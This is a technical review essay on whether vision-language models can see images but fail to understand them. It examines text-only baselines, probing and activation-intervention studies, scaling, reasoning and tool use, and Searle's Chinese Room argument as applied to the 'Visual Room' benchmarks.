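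B-Clean also removes many sound questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 minus 0.8 cubed), so the procedure would remove about half of a benchmark even if its questions contained no clues to their answers. It removes a question for every model even when only one answered it correctly without the image. Gemini 3 Pro got about 717 MicroVQA questions right with images and 335 without, but only about 56 of the 717 remained after cleaning. The discarded questions therefore include more than 300 that it answered correctly only with the image.

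The remaining questions are biased against models that fall back on the text, because every model answered them wrongly from the text alone. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing, although with 240 questions the shortfall could also be due to chance. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) shows that this kind of selection can make the answers predictable. On clips chosen because the words point to the wrong answer, reversing a text-only model's answers gave 94.4% accuracy without any sound or picture. On the other clips, it gave 0.7%.

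Asadi and colleagues warn that cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models that were used in the cleaning. Goyal and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing a question with a second picture that changes the right answer, but these pictures take much more work to collect. An easier way to find out which parts of a question give away the answer is to withhold them one at a time. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) tests models on each question in full, without the image, without the question text, and with only the answer options.

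### Sarcasm without the picture

In the first Visual Room study, Zhang and colleagues asked the models whether a Reddit post was sarcastic after removing either the image or the text. Random guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Image and text | Without the image | Without the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.6% | 76.6% | 66.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0% | 79.3% | 59.2% |
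| Qwen-VL-Plus | 81.3% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 79.5% | 79.7% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| Average | 79.8% | 76.4% | 65.2% |

GPT-4V kept 89% of its accuracy without the image, or 75% after the correction for guessing. Removing the image lowered the six models' scores by 3.4 points on average, and removing the text lowered them by 14.6. GLM-4V-Plus and DeepSeek-VL did no worse without the image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image and text play strong complementary roles, which is a fair conclusion for GPT-4V but not for all six models.

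Zhang and colleagues removed the image, the post's text and the human-written description of the image in turn, but they don't specify whether the description stayed in the prompt when they removed the image. If it did, the model still had visual information in words when it scored 76.6%, and the real text-only baseline could be lower.

It is fair for a model to use the text, since the caption is part of the joke and a person would read it too. GPT-4V's gap, its error rate on the sarcasm question after a correct description, was 11.4%. A model that described every picture perfectly but ignored the pictures when answering the question would be right about as often as GPT-4V without the image, so its gap would be roughly 23%. That is a better baseline for GPT-4V's result than the 50% expected from random guessing, and it puts GPT-4V only about halfway from ignoring the pictures to making no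 mistakes.

### How guessable questions distort a gap

A gap between two scores is affected whenever one kind of question is easier to answer blind than the other. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model can work out the answer from the image for a share s of the questions, and gets a share g of the rest right from the wording alone. Its score is then

score = s + (1 − s) × g

| Invented case | Answers found from the image (perception / cognition) | Success on the rest (perception / cognition) | Scores (perception / cognition) | Gap in scores |
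|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 60% / 60% | 25% / 25% | 70% / 70% | 0 |
| Gap created | 60% / 60% | 75% / 25% | 90% / 70% | 20 points |
| Gap hidden | 80% / 60% | 50% / 75% | 90% / 90% | 0 |
| Gap reversed | 80% / 60% | 25% / 75% | 85% / 90% | −5 points |

The created gap could come from perception questions like "Is there a dog in the picture?", if the answer is nearly always yes. Here the model is equally good at perception and cognition, but scores 20 points higher on perception. In the last two cases the model really is worse at cognition, but the wording of the cognition questions raises its score enough to offset this. A question about why a woman at a graduation is crying, with "she is proud" among the options, could have this effect.

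Pythia scored slightly higher on reasoning than on perception. This may be a real example of the last case, if Pythia relied on shortcuts as Selvaraju and colleagues suspected.

A text-only baseline for each kind of question reveals the distortion. If the model is as successful at guessing on all the questions as on those it can't answer from the image, its score without the image is g, and

s = (score − g) / (1 − g)

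For the perception questions in the second case, this gives (0.90 − 0.75) / 0.25, or 60%, the same as for cognition. The correction is only rough for real questions, because those that are easy to answer from the image are often easy to guess as well, but it is still better than comparing the raw scores.

### Which studies withheld the image

None of the main gap studies reports scores without the image for both perception and cognition questions. Zhang and colleagues tested only the sarcasm question this way. Their perception task, a free description of the image, is hard to pass without seeing it, so their perception score depends on the image, while their cognition score depends largely on the text.

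*Visual Room 2.0* reports no text-only baseline, which would be especially useful because nearly all its questions are multiple choice. Some of the low-level cognition questions ask whether one statement follows from another, and a model might answer these without the picture. That could have raised the low-level cognition score (82.3%) and made the 8-point gap smaller. But a question about the main colour of a car has only a few likely answers, and easy guesses of that kind could have made the gap larger. Without a baseline for each level, nobody can tell which effect is stronger.

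*VRIQ* compares models with chance and with people, but its main results include no run without the images. People checked the natural-image puzzles for shortcuts, such as an answer option that stands out even to someone who doesn't know the rule, but Asadi and colleagues argue that manual checks miss many of the patterns that models exploit. The risk of models scoring well without the images is probably smaller here than for the Reddit posts, because the panels and answer options are pictures, and a model that can't see them has little information to use.

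*Humanity's Sixth Sense* reports that its strongest model at the time scored 6.6% without the image. This low score supports the claim that its tasks need the picture, and free-form answers make lucky guesses rarer, but all its questions are about cognition. Other benchmarks, such as *CausalVQA*, choose their questions using answers given without the visual input, which biases the remaining questions against models in the same way as B-Clean.

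## Is the visual information inside the model when the answer is wrong?

Withholding the image shows how much a model's answers depend on it, but not why the model answers incorrectly when it has the image. Researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, to find out whether it failed to encode the relevant detail or failed to use it.

Researchers mainly use probes, which learn to predict a fact about the image from the model's activations. If a probe succeeds on new images, the activations contain the fact in some form. Attention maps show which parts of the image a model draws on most at each layer. Interventions change the activations to test whether the answer also changes.

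### A probing experiment step by step

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. They used a program to draw simple diagrams of five lettered shapes connected by arrows, so they knew the correct labels for each diagram, such as the colour of the arrow between A and B or its direction.

In the first test, the model answered questions about the diagrams in words. It named the arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But it got the arrow's direction right only 53.9% of the time, and it correctly judged whether a path of several arrows led from one shape to another only 55.9% of the time. Guessing would score 50% on both.

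The researchers then saved the model's vector at every layer and position and trained probes of the form

predicted label = the label with the highest score in Wh + b

where h is the saved vector, W a table of weights and b a list of constants. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. Training adjusts W and b and leaves the model as it was.

In a first attempt, some probes were almost perfect because they reported whatever colour was in a patch, without identifying which shape was A. The researchers removed this shortcut by adding diagrams with no shape A, for which the right label was "none". They tested the probes on diagrams with layouts that hadn't appeared in training.

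Probes could read a shape's colour and form from the image encoder's vectors near that shape, and could read counts from vectors almost anywhere, including the background. For most properties, probe accuracy rose sharply at the question's words for the target, which suggests that the language model gathers the visual information there. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that information about direction and paths is present even though the model's accuracy is near chance.

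The evidence for paths is weak because both the probes and the model's answers were only slightly better than chance. Each layer's score also comes from its best position, and the best of several hundred positions can beat chance by luck.

To find out whether the model uses the information the probes detect, the researchers replaced the vectors at the most informative positions with an average vector, then did the same at an equal number of random positions. In a late layer of the encoder, replacing the informative vectors lowered accuracy on the question about a shape's form by 55.7 points more than replacing random ones, so the model evidently relies on them. The test couldn't show whether this also holds for the questions about direction and paths, because the model already answered those near chance and had almost no accuracy to lose.

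### When the encoder does better than the whole model

The best-known comparison is *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025). It uses tasks that need little background knowledge, such as finding the point in a second photograph that corresponds to a marked point in the first. The researchers scored the encoder alone by picking the candidate point whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point, and scored the whole model by asking it for the letter of the right candidate. The developers of these models had trained only the connector, so the encoder was the same in both tests. The table shows the results for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

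| Task | Guessing | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two photographs of one scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match a part on two different objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Say which of two pictures shares an art style | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

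On the two matching tasks, the model did no better with the photographs than with a blank image. The visual information could still be read out after the connector and through most of the language model's layers. Training the language model on a task usually helped more than training the encoder or the connector, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is how the language model uses visual information. Three open models then in wide use, Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, showed the same kind of drop.

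If the encoder has captured the relevant information and the model still answers wrongly, the model has failed to use that information. This complicates both sides of the dispute about the perception–cognition gap. A low score on a test of precise perception, such as BabyVision, doesn't show that the encoder missed the details. Failing to use visual information also differs from failing to understand what a scene means, because matching two points requires no insight into feelings or motives. These probing studies cover perception questions almost exclusively. A probe could test whether a model has registered the tears in the photograph of the person with the acceptance letter, but whether they are tears of joy also depends on the caption.

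The comparison in *Hidden in plain sight* also favours the encoder, because the researchers supply the exact locations of the points, while the model has to find the markers, compare the points and turn the result into a letter. Zhaoning Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, measured how much this kind of help matters. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 41% when matching a squiggle in one image to an identical copy in another, with four options. A readout that compared the vectors at the known locations scored 100%, but only because the copies were pixel-identical. A probe limited to the position from which the model gives its answer scored 64%, which reduced the gap from 59 points to 23, or to 21 after a correction for the model's preference for certain letters.

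On photographs of two different objects of the same kind, such as two dogs, the model scored 43.8% and the probe at the answer position scored 43.3%. A readout of the image regions scored 16 points higher than the probe. So for the squiggles, the result of the comparison reached the answer position but the model's answer didn't reflect it, whereas for the photographs most of the useful information didn't reach that position.

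*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models do best on matching tasks when they can name what they see, which would explain why they struggle with squiggles. But Zhang found that the gap between the probe's score and the model's was almost as large for shapes with ordinary names (19 points) as for squiggles (21 points). Having a name raised both scores.

### Looking in the right place

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used attention instead of probes. Attention lets each vector in a layer draw on others, and its weights show how much each part of the image contributes. The researchers compared these weights with regions that people had marked as containing the evidence for an answer. In the later layers, models gave much more weight to the marked regions than to the rest of the image, even when they answered wrongly.

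They then used the attention weights to dim the parts of the picture that got little attention, by up to half, and asked again. Across eight open models and four sets of questions, mostly about text in documents, receipts and photographs, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 73.4% to 78.4%, which removes a little under a fifth of its errors.

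The gains are weaker evidence of unused knowledge than they seem. The researchers couldn't extract attention from the four LLaVA and InternVL models because of a technical problem, so they used highlighting from Qwen2.5-VL instead. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore doesn't show that this model had found the evidence itself. A model can also attend to the right region and still misread it, for example by mistaking a 3 for an 8 in the total on a receipt. Dimming the surroundings may simply make the digit easier to read.

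*Where To Look?* (S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) gives another reason for caution. When the researchers traced which image vectors affected the answer, the most influential ones often lay outside the region the question was about.

### Does the model rely on what a probe finds?

The usual objection to probes is that they are trained, so they can learn to use traces of information that the model ignores. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on construction sites, points out that probe accuracy shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. A probe may also succeed without using the image. When Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, trained probes on the question alone, most did no better than chance. But the probe for identifying partly hidden shapes did better, because the list of options in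 the question gave some information about the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes. In the squiggle task, Zhaoning Zhang removed the signal the probe had detected, and in other runs made it two or four times as strong. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The probe had found real information, but the model's answer didn't depend on it in that form.

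Each layer of the model contains many attention heads, which each set their own attention weights. Zhang also found that a small set of these heads (32 in Qwen3-VL-8B) carried the comparison between the two images. Scrambling the attention weights of this set lowered accuracy by up to 32 points, compared with at most 7 for other sets of heads. Training only this set, 0.02% of the model's parameters, raised accuracy on the photographs by 25 to 28 points. Because the encoder stayed the same, this gain is much stronger evidence than a probe score that the encoder had supplied enough information.

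Another test swaps activations between two nearly identical pictures. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pairs such as an ordinary ostrich and one edited to have three legs, and asked how many legs the animal has. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was right about 138 of 197 ordinary pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. In about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer favoured the correct number. The proportion was 62.5% for the 7B version.

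The researchers then ran the 3B model on the ordinary picture and replaced the vector at the end of the question with the one from the edited picture, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this barely changed the model's preference between the two numbers, although probes could read the true count there. The effect grew sharply at layer 27 of 36. Even the largest effect was modest, because replacing the vector in the last layer gives the same output as showing the model the edited picture, and the model got nearly all of the edited pictures wrong.

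Swaps can also show that a model does use the information. Xu and colleagues exchanged image vectors between pairs of scenes with different answers, and in early and middle layers this shifted the model's scores towards the other scene's answer. In some late layers, probes could still read the answer, but the swap no longer had a consistent effect. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model that recovered the right answer from an image of pure noise and the word vectors saved from a run on the real image. The word vectors therefore already contained enough information about the image when they were saved.

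Some interventions don't isolate information that a model has but doesn't use. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) blurred the part of an image that a question was about. On 83 examples, probes on the encoders of six open models could tell blurred images from clean ones 72–79% of the time, while the models' answers changed in only 2–11% of cases. Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first to report a gap of at least 0.66. But he chose the 83 examples because blurring hardly affected one of the models' outputs, so a low rate of change was likely. The subtraction also doesn't account for the 50% a probe would score by guessing, and a probe that detects blur doesn't necessarily detect the fact needed to answer the question. If the object is still recognisable after blurring, the answer may also rightly stay the same.

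Probes can also miss information, so a failed probe on the encoder doesn't prove that the model lacks it. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a model answered questions about some concepts correctly at least 93% of the time, although the best probe reached at most 67%. Three of the five worst cases involved part of a person, such as the hair or the face. The probes used an average of all the person's patches, which probably diluted the few that mattered. Takishita, Gala and colleagues also found, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), that the language model can largely make up for weakened image vectors.

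### Detecting answers that don't come from the image

Asadi and colleagues suggested that models may answer from an imagined picture even when a real one is present, but the reply alone doesn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this by probing the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

The researchers asked each question with and without its image. If the two answers matched and were worded similarly, they labelled the reply given with the image "mirage-like". They labelled it "non-mirage-like" if the model replied that it couldn't answer when the image was missing. They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times, and kept pairs of wordings about the same image where one produced a mirage and the other didn't. This stops a probe from succeeding just by recognising the topic. As a further check, they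 trained a classifier on only the words of the replies. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on activations | Classifier on words | Probe on the difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% | 97.4% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 90.8% |
| | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% | 96.0% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% | 79.4% |
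| | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% | 76.2% |

The ordinary probes beat the word classifier in every row, but in two rows by three points or less, and the test sets had at most about 100 examples. The probe in the last column scores much higher. Its input was the activations with the image minus those without it, averaged in some versions over the words of the reply. Its labels also come from comparing the replies with and without the image, so it may partly be measuring how similar the two replies were, which is how the researchers defined a mirage.

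The labels are also a proxy. If a model uses an X-ray to reach its answer but would have given the same answer in similar words without the image, its answer is still labelled a mirage.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question, and in the other it forms false visual content and answers from that. The researchers base this on differences between benchmarks. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the mirage-like examples from VQA-RAD as needing the image, compared with about half of those from the other two benchmarks, and probes worked best on VQA-RAD. If the second kind exists, removing guessable questions from a benchmark wouldn't eliminate it. The researchers call their evidence correlational and leave the causal test to later work.

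### Small models and strong ones

Researchers need access to a model's activations to run these experiments, which rules out most of the strongest models for anyone outside the companies that make them. Nearly all the models here have between 2 and 32 billion parameters, while the language model in Lee and colleagues' system has 743 billion. Most of the experiments also test answers the model gives without reasoning first.

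The results within this range show no consistent trend with model size. In Zhaoning Zhang's squiggle task, the gap between probe and answer grew from the 2B to the 4B version of Qwen3-VL and shrank from the 8B to the 32B version. On photographs, the gap stayed about the same at every size. In Genpei Zhang's experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-32B was insensitive to blurring about as often as the 7B version.

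## Do larger models, longer reasoning and tools close the gap?

The strongest models are much larger than those in the probing experiments, reason at length, and can often crop or enlarge an image as they work. Any of these could help a model that has the relevant visual information but doesn't use it. Researchers have tested all three, but seldom in a way that separates seeing from understanding.

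### Larger models

Li and colleagues also tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL in *Visual Room 2.0*. The perception score rose from 0.80 with 2 billion parameters to 0.84 with 32 billion, and the cognition score rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The gap between the scores narrowed from 15 points to 9, although Li and colleagues describe it as widening. Cognition errors fell by 29% and perception errors by 20%.

The gap was still 9 points after a sixteenfold increase in model size. At the same rate per doubling, it would disappear at about two trillion parameters, but four models are too few to show that the trend continues. Some of the ten-point gain in cognition may come from the posts' text, because a larger language model is better at working out a joke from its caption. The study has no text-only baseline to check this.

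Larger models can even be worse at perception than smaller ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four open families on 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks. They compared every pair of models within a family on each type of question, and counted a reversal when the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate was 14.4% on BLINK, the test of basic visual skills, and 2.3% on the university-level questions of MMMU.

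A lead of five questions can easily be due to chance, and Saxena and colleagues treat their significance tests as exploratory. The largest reversals, however, are too big to be due to chance. On BLINK's jigsaw task, the 4B version of Qwen3-VL got 84% right and the 32B version 62%. Saxena and colleagues also point to a counting benchmark in the Qwen developers' report, where accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9% to 80.5% as the model grew from 2B to 4B to 8B. *KidVis* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3-VL's basic visual skills peaked at 8B and were worse at 30B, though the 30B version is hard to compare with the 8B version because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time.

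Models within a family can also differ in their image encoders and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of size. They do show that a developer's larger model can be better at reasoning but worse at visual perception than its smaller one.

Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, varied the image resolution as well as the model. They tested 26 Qwen and InternVL models on four benchmarks of high-resolution images, and fitted the share of wrong answers to

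error = e + A/N^α + B/R^β

where N is the size of the language model and R the number of image vectors it receives, which usually grows with resolution. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the results. The remaining term, e, is the error that would be left if both N and R grew without limit.

The estimated e averaged 15.5% for reasoning questions and 7.3% for perception questions. On these benchmarks, scaling was therefore less likely to fix reasoning than perception, whereas in Li and colleagues' results cognition gained more from size. The two findings are compatible, because higher resolution can remove perception errors that a larger language model can't. The difference between the averages depends on a few cases, and the median e was practically zero for both kinds of question. The published percentages are consistent with an e of 20% or more in five of 15 estimates for reasoning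 and five of 25 for perception.

### Longer reasoning

Qwen3-VL also comes in "thinking" versions, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and colleagues compared them with the ordinary versions on the same questions. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Size | Perception | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| 4B | −5.3 | +0.2 |
| 8B | −0.4 | +0.3 |
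| 32B | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| Average | −1.6 | −0.45 |

With about 1,050 questions of each kind, changes of up to three points could be due to chance, and only the 4B model's drop in perception is larger than that. Longer reasoning gave no measurable help with emotions, sarcasm or motives. On average it narrowed the gap by about a point, but only because perception scores fell further than cognition scores.

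Other studies found that the effect of step-by-step reasoning depends on the task. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compared 14 ordinary models and 8 reasoning models on 12 tasks. Reasoning helped with mathematics, science and questions about several images, but it could make models worse at counting and locating objects. In *The Perceptual Observatory Characterizing Robustness and Grounding in MLLMs* (2025), the thinking version of InternVL-3.5-8B did worse than the ordinary one on the perception tasks.

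*VRIQ* shows a similar split in a stronger model. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its average from 67.3% to 70.9% on the abstract puzzles and from 66.1% to 67.0% on the natural-image puzzles. The scores imply that it solved about 20 more of the 133 abstract sequences and 14 more of the 106 abstract odd-one-out puzzles, but 11 fewer of the 210 abstract 3D puzzles and 7 fewer of the 141 grids. The gains came on puzzles that depend mostly on finding a rule, but the grids also depend on this and the model did worse on them. The researchers ran each setting only once, so some of these changes are probably noise. The results fit Kelly and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning helps less with images than with text.

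One reason may be that a model pays less attention to the image as its reasoning gets longer. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested this by swapping the image partway through a model's reasoning and adding a sentence such as "Wait, let me look at the image again" to prompt it to check. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking responded correctly to the new image 88.8% of the time when its earlier reasoning was deleted, but 34.1% of the time when all of it was kept. With the reasoning kept, accuracy recovered to 85.4% when the request to look again came as a new turn in the conversation. The model could evidently see the new image, but tended to continue from what it had already written.

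*Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) links such failures to attention, because models gave more weight to the relevant part of the image when they answered correctly. This correlation may arise partly because the relevant part is easier to find in easy questions.

How the model reasons also matters. *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026) trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to link its reasoning steps to regions of the image. On two spatial benchmarks, the trained 4B version scored between the original 12B and 27B versions, and on two others it beat the 27B version. A 4B model trained to reason without marking regions did much worse, but its reasoning kept getting shorter during training, which may explain part of the difference.

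### Tools

The largest gains in VRIQ came from tools. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 on all 1,391 puzzles with and without tools for cropping, enlarging and rotating images and running programs. Tools raised its average score from 55.8% to 82.7% on natural images and from 33.8% to 50.4% on abstract ones.

| Natural-image puzzles | Without tools | With tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D visualisation | 48.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
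| Rotation | 40.2% | 91.8% | 98.3% |
| Grids | 62.3% | 75.3% | 96.7% |
| Odd one out | 59.1% | 69.8% | 98.3% |
| Sequences | 69.0% | 80.0% | 98.3% |

The tools changed several things at once, so o3's gain with them doesn't necessarily mean that it saw the images better. In one puzzle, a compass turns further in each picture and the model has to choose the next one. The model cropped the pictures, made a rotated copy of the compass and compared it with the answer options, so it could match two pictures instead of imagining the rotation. In other cases the gain may have come from the programs or from the extra computation. VRIQ describes the tools as a bundle and doesn't attribute the gain to any one of them.

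The diagnostic subset can't settle this either, because it lacks the puzzles where tools helped most and the researchers didn't test o3 on it.

Many errors also remained with tools. On the abstract 3D puzzles, tools raised o3's score only from 23.8% to 35.2%, where guessing would score 25%. On one abstract grid, o3 worked for 352 seconds, making 13 crops and eight attempts to detect circles with a program, but still undercounted them. It also missed the rule that a circle black in both of the first two columns disappears from the third.

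*Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) is more pessimistic about a related method, in which a model generates extra visual tokens while reasoning. It concludes from the model's failures that processing the image again is unlikely to recover evidence that the vision encoder missed. Enlarging a crop may work better, because a small detail then fills more patches and the encoder might capture it.

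### From one generation to the next

VRIQ also compares models of different ages. Each score in the table is the average of the five kinds of puzzle.

| Model | Abstract | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mostly older or smaller models (mean) | 26.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.3% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.0% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 70.9% | 67.0% |
| People | 90.3% | 97.7% |

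The 17 models scored barely above chance on the abstract puzzles and 64 points below people. The best 2026 model scored 19 points below them. The human baseline comes from 20 volunteers, who each solved 30 puzzles without a time limit.

Progress was uneven across puzzle types. Mean accuracy on abstract rotation puzzles rose from 25.8% for the 17 earlier models to 72.2% for the three newer ones, but on abstract 3D puzzles it rose only from 28.1% to 34.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.8% of the abstract rotation puzzles but only 35.1% of the rotation puzzles with natural images, while the other two newer models solved over 74% of those. No single shared weakness therefore explains the three models' remaining errors.

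The test conditions also favoured some models. GPT-5.6 Sol could write up to 16,384 tokens per puzzle, while the shared script limited the other commercial models to 1,024. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 ran without reasoning. If hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, some models may have run out of tokens before giving an answer. This could explain part of the difference on abstract sequences, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 25.6%. Tools matter too, since o3, a model from 2025, beat all three newer models on natural images once it had tools, which the newer models lacked.

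These scores measure how far models are behind people, not the gap between perception and cognition. *Visual Room 2.0* allows a rough comparison of that gap across model generations, because Li and colleagues tested three OpenAI models from different years on the same questions. The averages come from their published scores.

| Model | Perception | Cognition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (2023) | 79.8% | 71.4% | 8.4 points |
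| o1 (2024) | 79.3% | 72.3% | 7.1 points |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 80.3% | 76.3% | 4.0 points |

The gap halved in two years. GPT-5 beat GPT-4V on both multiple-choice perception levels, but perception seemed not to improve because GPT-5 scored lower on the free description (69.0% against 73.3%). Its descriptions may have been less accurate, or may just have matched the short reference descriptions less closely. Without the description question, the gap falls only from 11.7 points to 9.6, so about half of the narrowing depends on how the researchers scored descriptions.

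Models have clearly improved on harder perception tests. In the PerceptionBench scores that Yao and colleagues reprint, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 1.2 and 10.9 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on seven abilities, from counting to judging depth. Models seemed to have stopped improving at perception in *Visual Room 2.0* probably in part because its questions are fairly easy.

### The newest models

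No benchmark seems to have measured perception and cognition separately for the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. The closest recent attempt is TheaterBench, which *When Perception Collides with Priors* (2026) introduced in November. Its video questions test perception, cognition or both at once. LLaVA-Video scored 72.6 on perception but 10.8 on the combined questions, and Qwen3-VL-Plus scored 70.9 on cognition but 24.7 on the combined questions. A model can therefore do well on one ability but poorly on questions that need both. Gemini 3 Flash, from 2025, had the best overall score, 81.7, only 1.6 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

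Newer models have been tested on perception alone. *MarrBench* (2026) tests them as agents on classic computer-vision tasks, such as outlining every gland in an image of tissue. Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.2 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 60.2 each, though the margins of error are about nine points. All ten models did worse on real images than on computer-generated ones, with Gemini scoring 40.8 on real images and 73.8 on generated ones. On a circuit board with two defects, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol marked one and missed the other, a thin trace.

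In *Humanity's First Exam*, the newer models differ from weaker ones mainly in reliability. Kelly and colleagues tested twelve models from three companies and found that each solved at least 98.5% of the question families at least once in four attempts, but the share solved on all four attempts ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon as the top three. The ranking combines questions with and without images, so it can't show whether perception improved faster than other abilities.

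GPT-6 Astra scored 28 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on *HumanSightBench*, which tests precise visual perception, and 19 points higher on the social questions in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. Both abilities improved a great deal in one generation, but the benchmarks have no common scale, so the figures don't show which improved more.

The perception–cognition gap probably narrowed between 2023 and 2025, at least on the Visual Room questions. The claim that the weakness has since moved from understanding to seeing is harder to support, because the perception questions of 2025 were mostly much easier than those of 2026. The same model could look weak at understanding in the earlier studies and at seeing in the later ones.

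## Does a gap in scores show that understanding is missing?

The Visual Room papers conclude that models can see a picture without understanding it. This goes further than reporting a gap in scores. They argue for it with a thought experiment about a system that never makes a mistake, and with a count of the mistakes that real models make. The count doesn't support the thought experiment. It may still show that models lack an ability, but only if nothing else explains the lost points.

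### Searle's room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't say so. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that could draw the same conclusion from stored information about restaurants, and some researchers thought these programs literally understood the stories.

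In the Chinese Room, Searle does a program's work by hand. He can tell Chinese characters apart only by their shapes, and he follows rules written in English to choose which ones to send back. Even if his answers are as good as a native speaker's, he doesn't understand Chinese. A computer that follows the same rules has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

The systems reply is that the whole room, including the rules, notes and stored texts, may understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, notes and texts and work outdoors, and would still not know the Chinese word for a hamburger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, several philosophers think this misses the point. David Cole imagines someone asking the room questions like "How tall are you?" The answers wouldn't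 describe Searle or reflect his memories and opinions, so if anyone understands the conversation, it isn't him, and his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody understands it.

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room understands nothing, but hold that a connection to the world would supply the missing meaning. A robot with a camera and arms could learn what a hamburger is by seeing and handling one. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, but he doesn't know that, and he is still only matching shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world, so other kinds might still work.

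### The same room with pictures

In the Visual Room, Zhang and colleagues gave the operator pictures instead of Chinese texts, which weakens the argument. Readers accept that Searle wouldn't understand the texts because they know what it is like to look at an unfamiliar script. But someone who receives a photograph of a person in tears recognises it at once. The operator would fail to recognise the picture only if it arrived as a list of numbers, a case Searle had already covered with his television camera. The Visual Room is therefore open to the same replies as Searle's Chinese Room.

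The Visual Room argument also applies to perception questions. An operator who writes "the car is red" after looking up some numbers understands red no better than irony. If the argument shows that models don't understand their answers, it shows this for both perception and cognition questions, so it gives no reason to expect lower scores on cognition questions.

### Why scores can't test the thought experiment

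Evidence supports a hypothesis H to the extent that it is more likely if H is true than if H is false:

odds of H after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | not H)

Searle assumed that the program's answers were perfect and still denied that it understood. His conclusion implies nothing about how many questions a program will get wrong, so the two probabilities on the right are about equal for any score. GPT-4V's 11.4% error rate on sarcasm after a correct description therefore doesn't change the odds that Searle is right, and neither would an error rate of zero. He also described his own grasp of German as partial but a computer's understanding as zero, and an 8-point gap can't show that understanding is zero.

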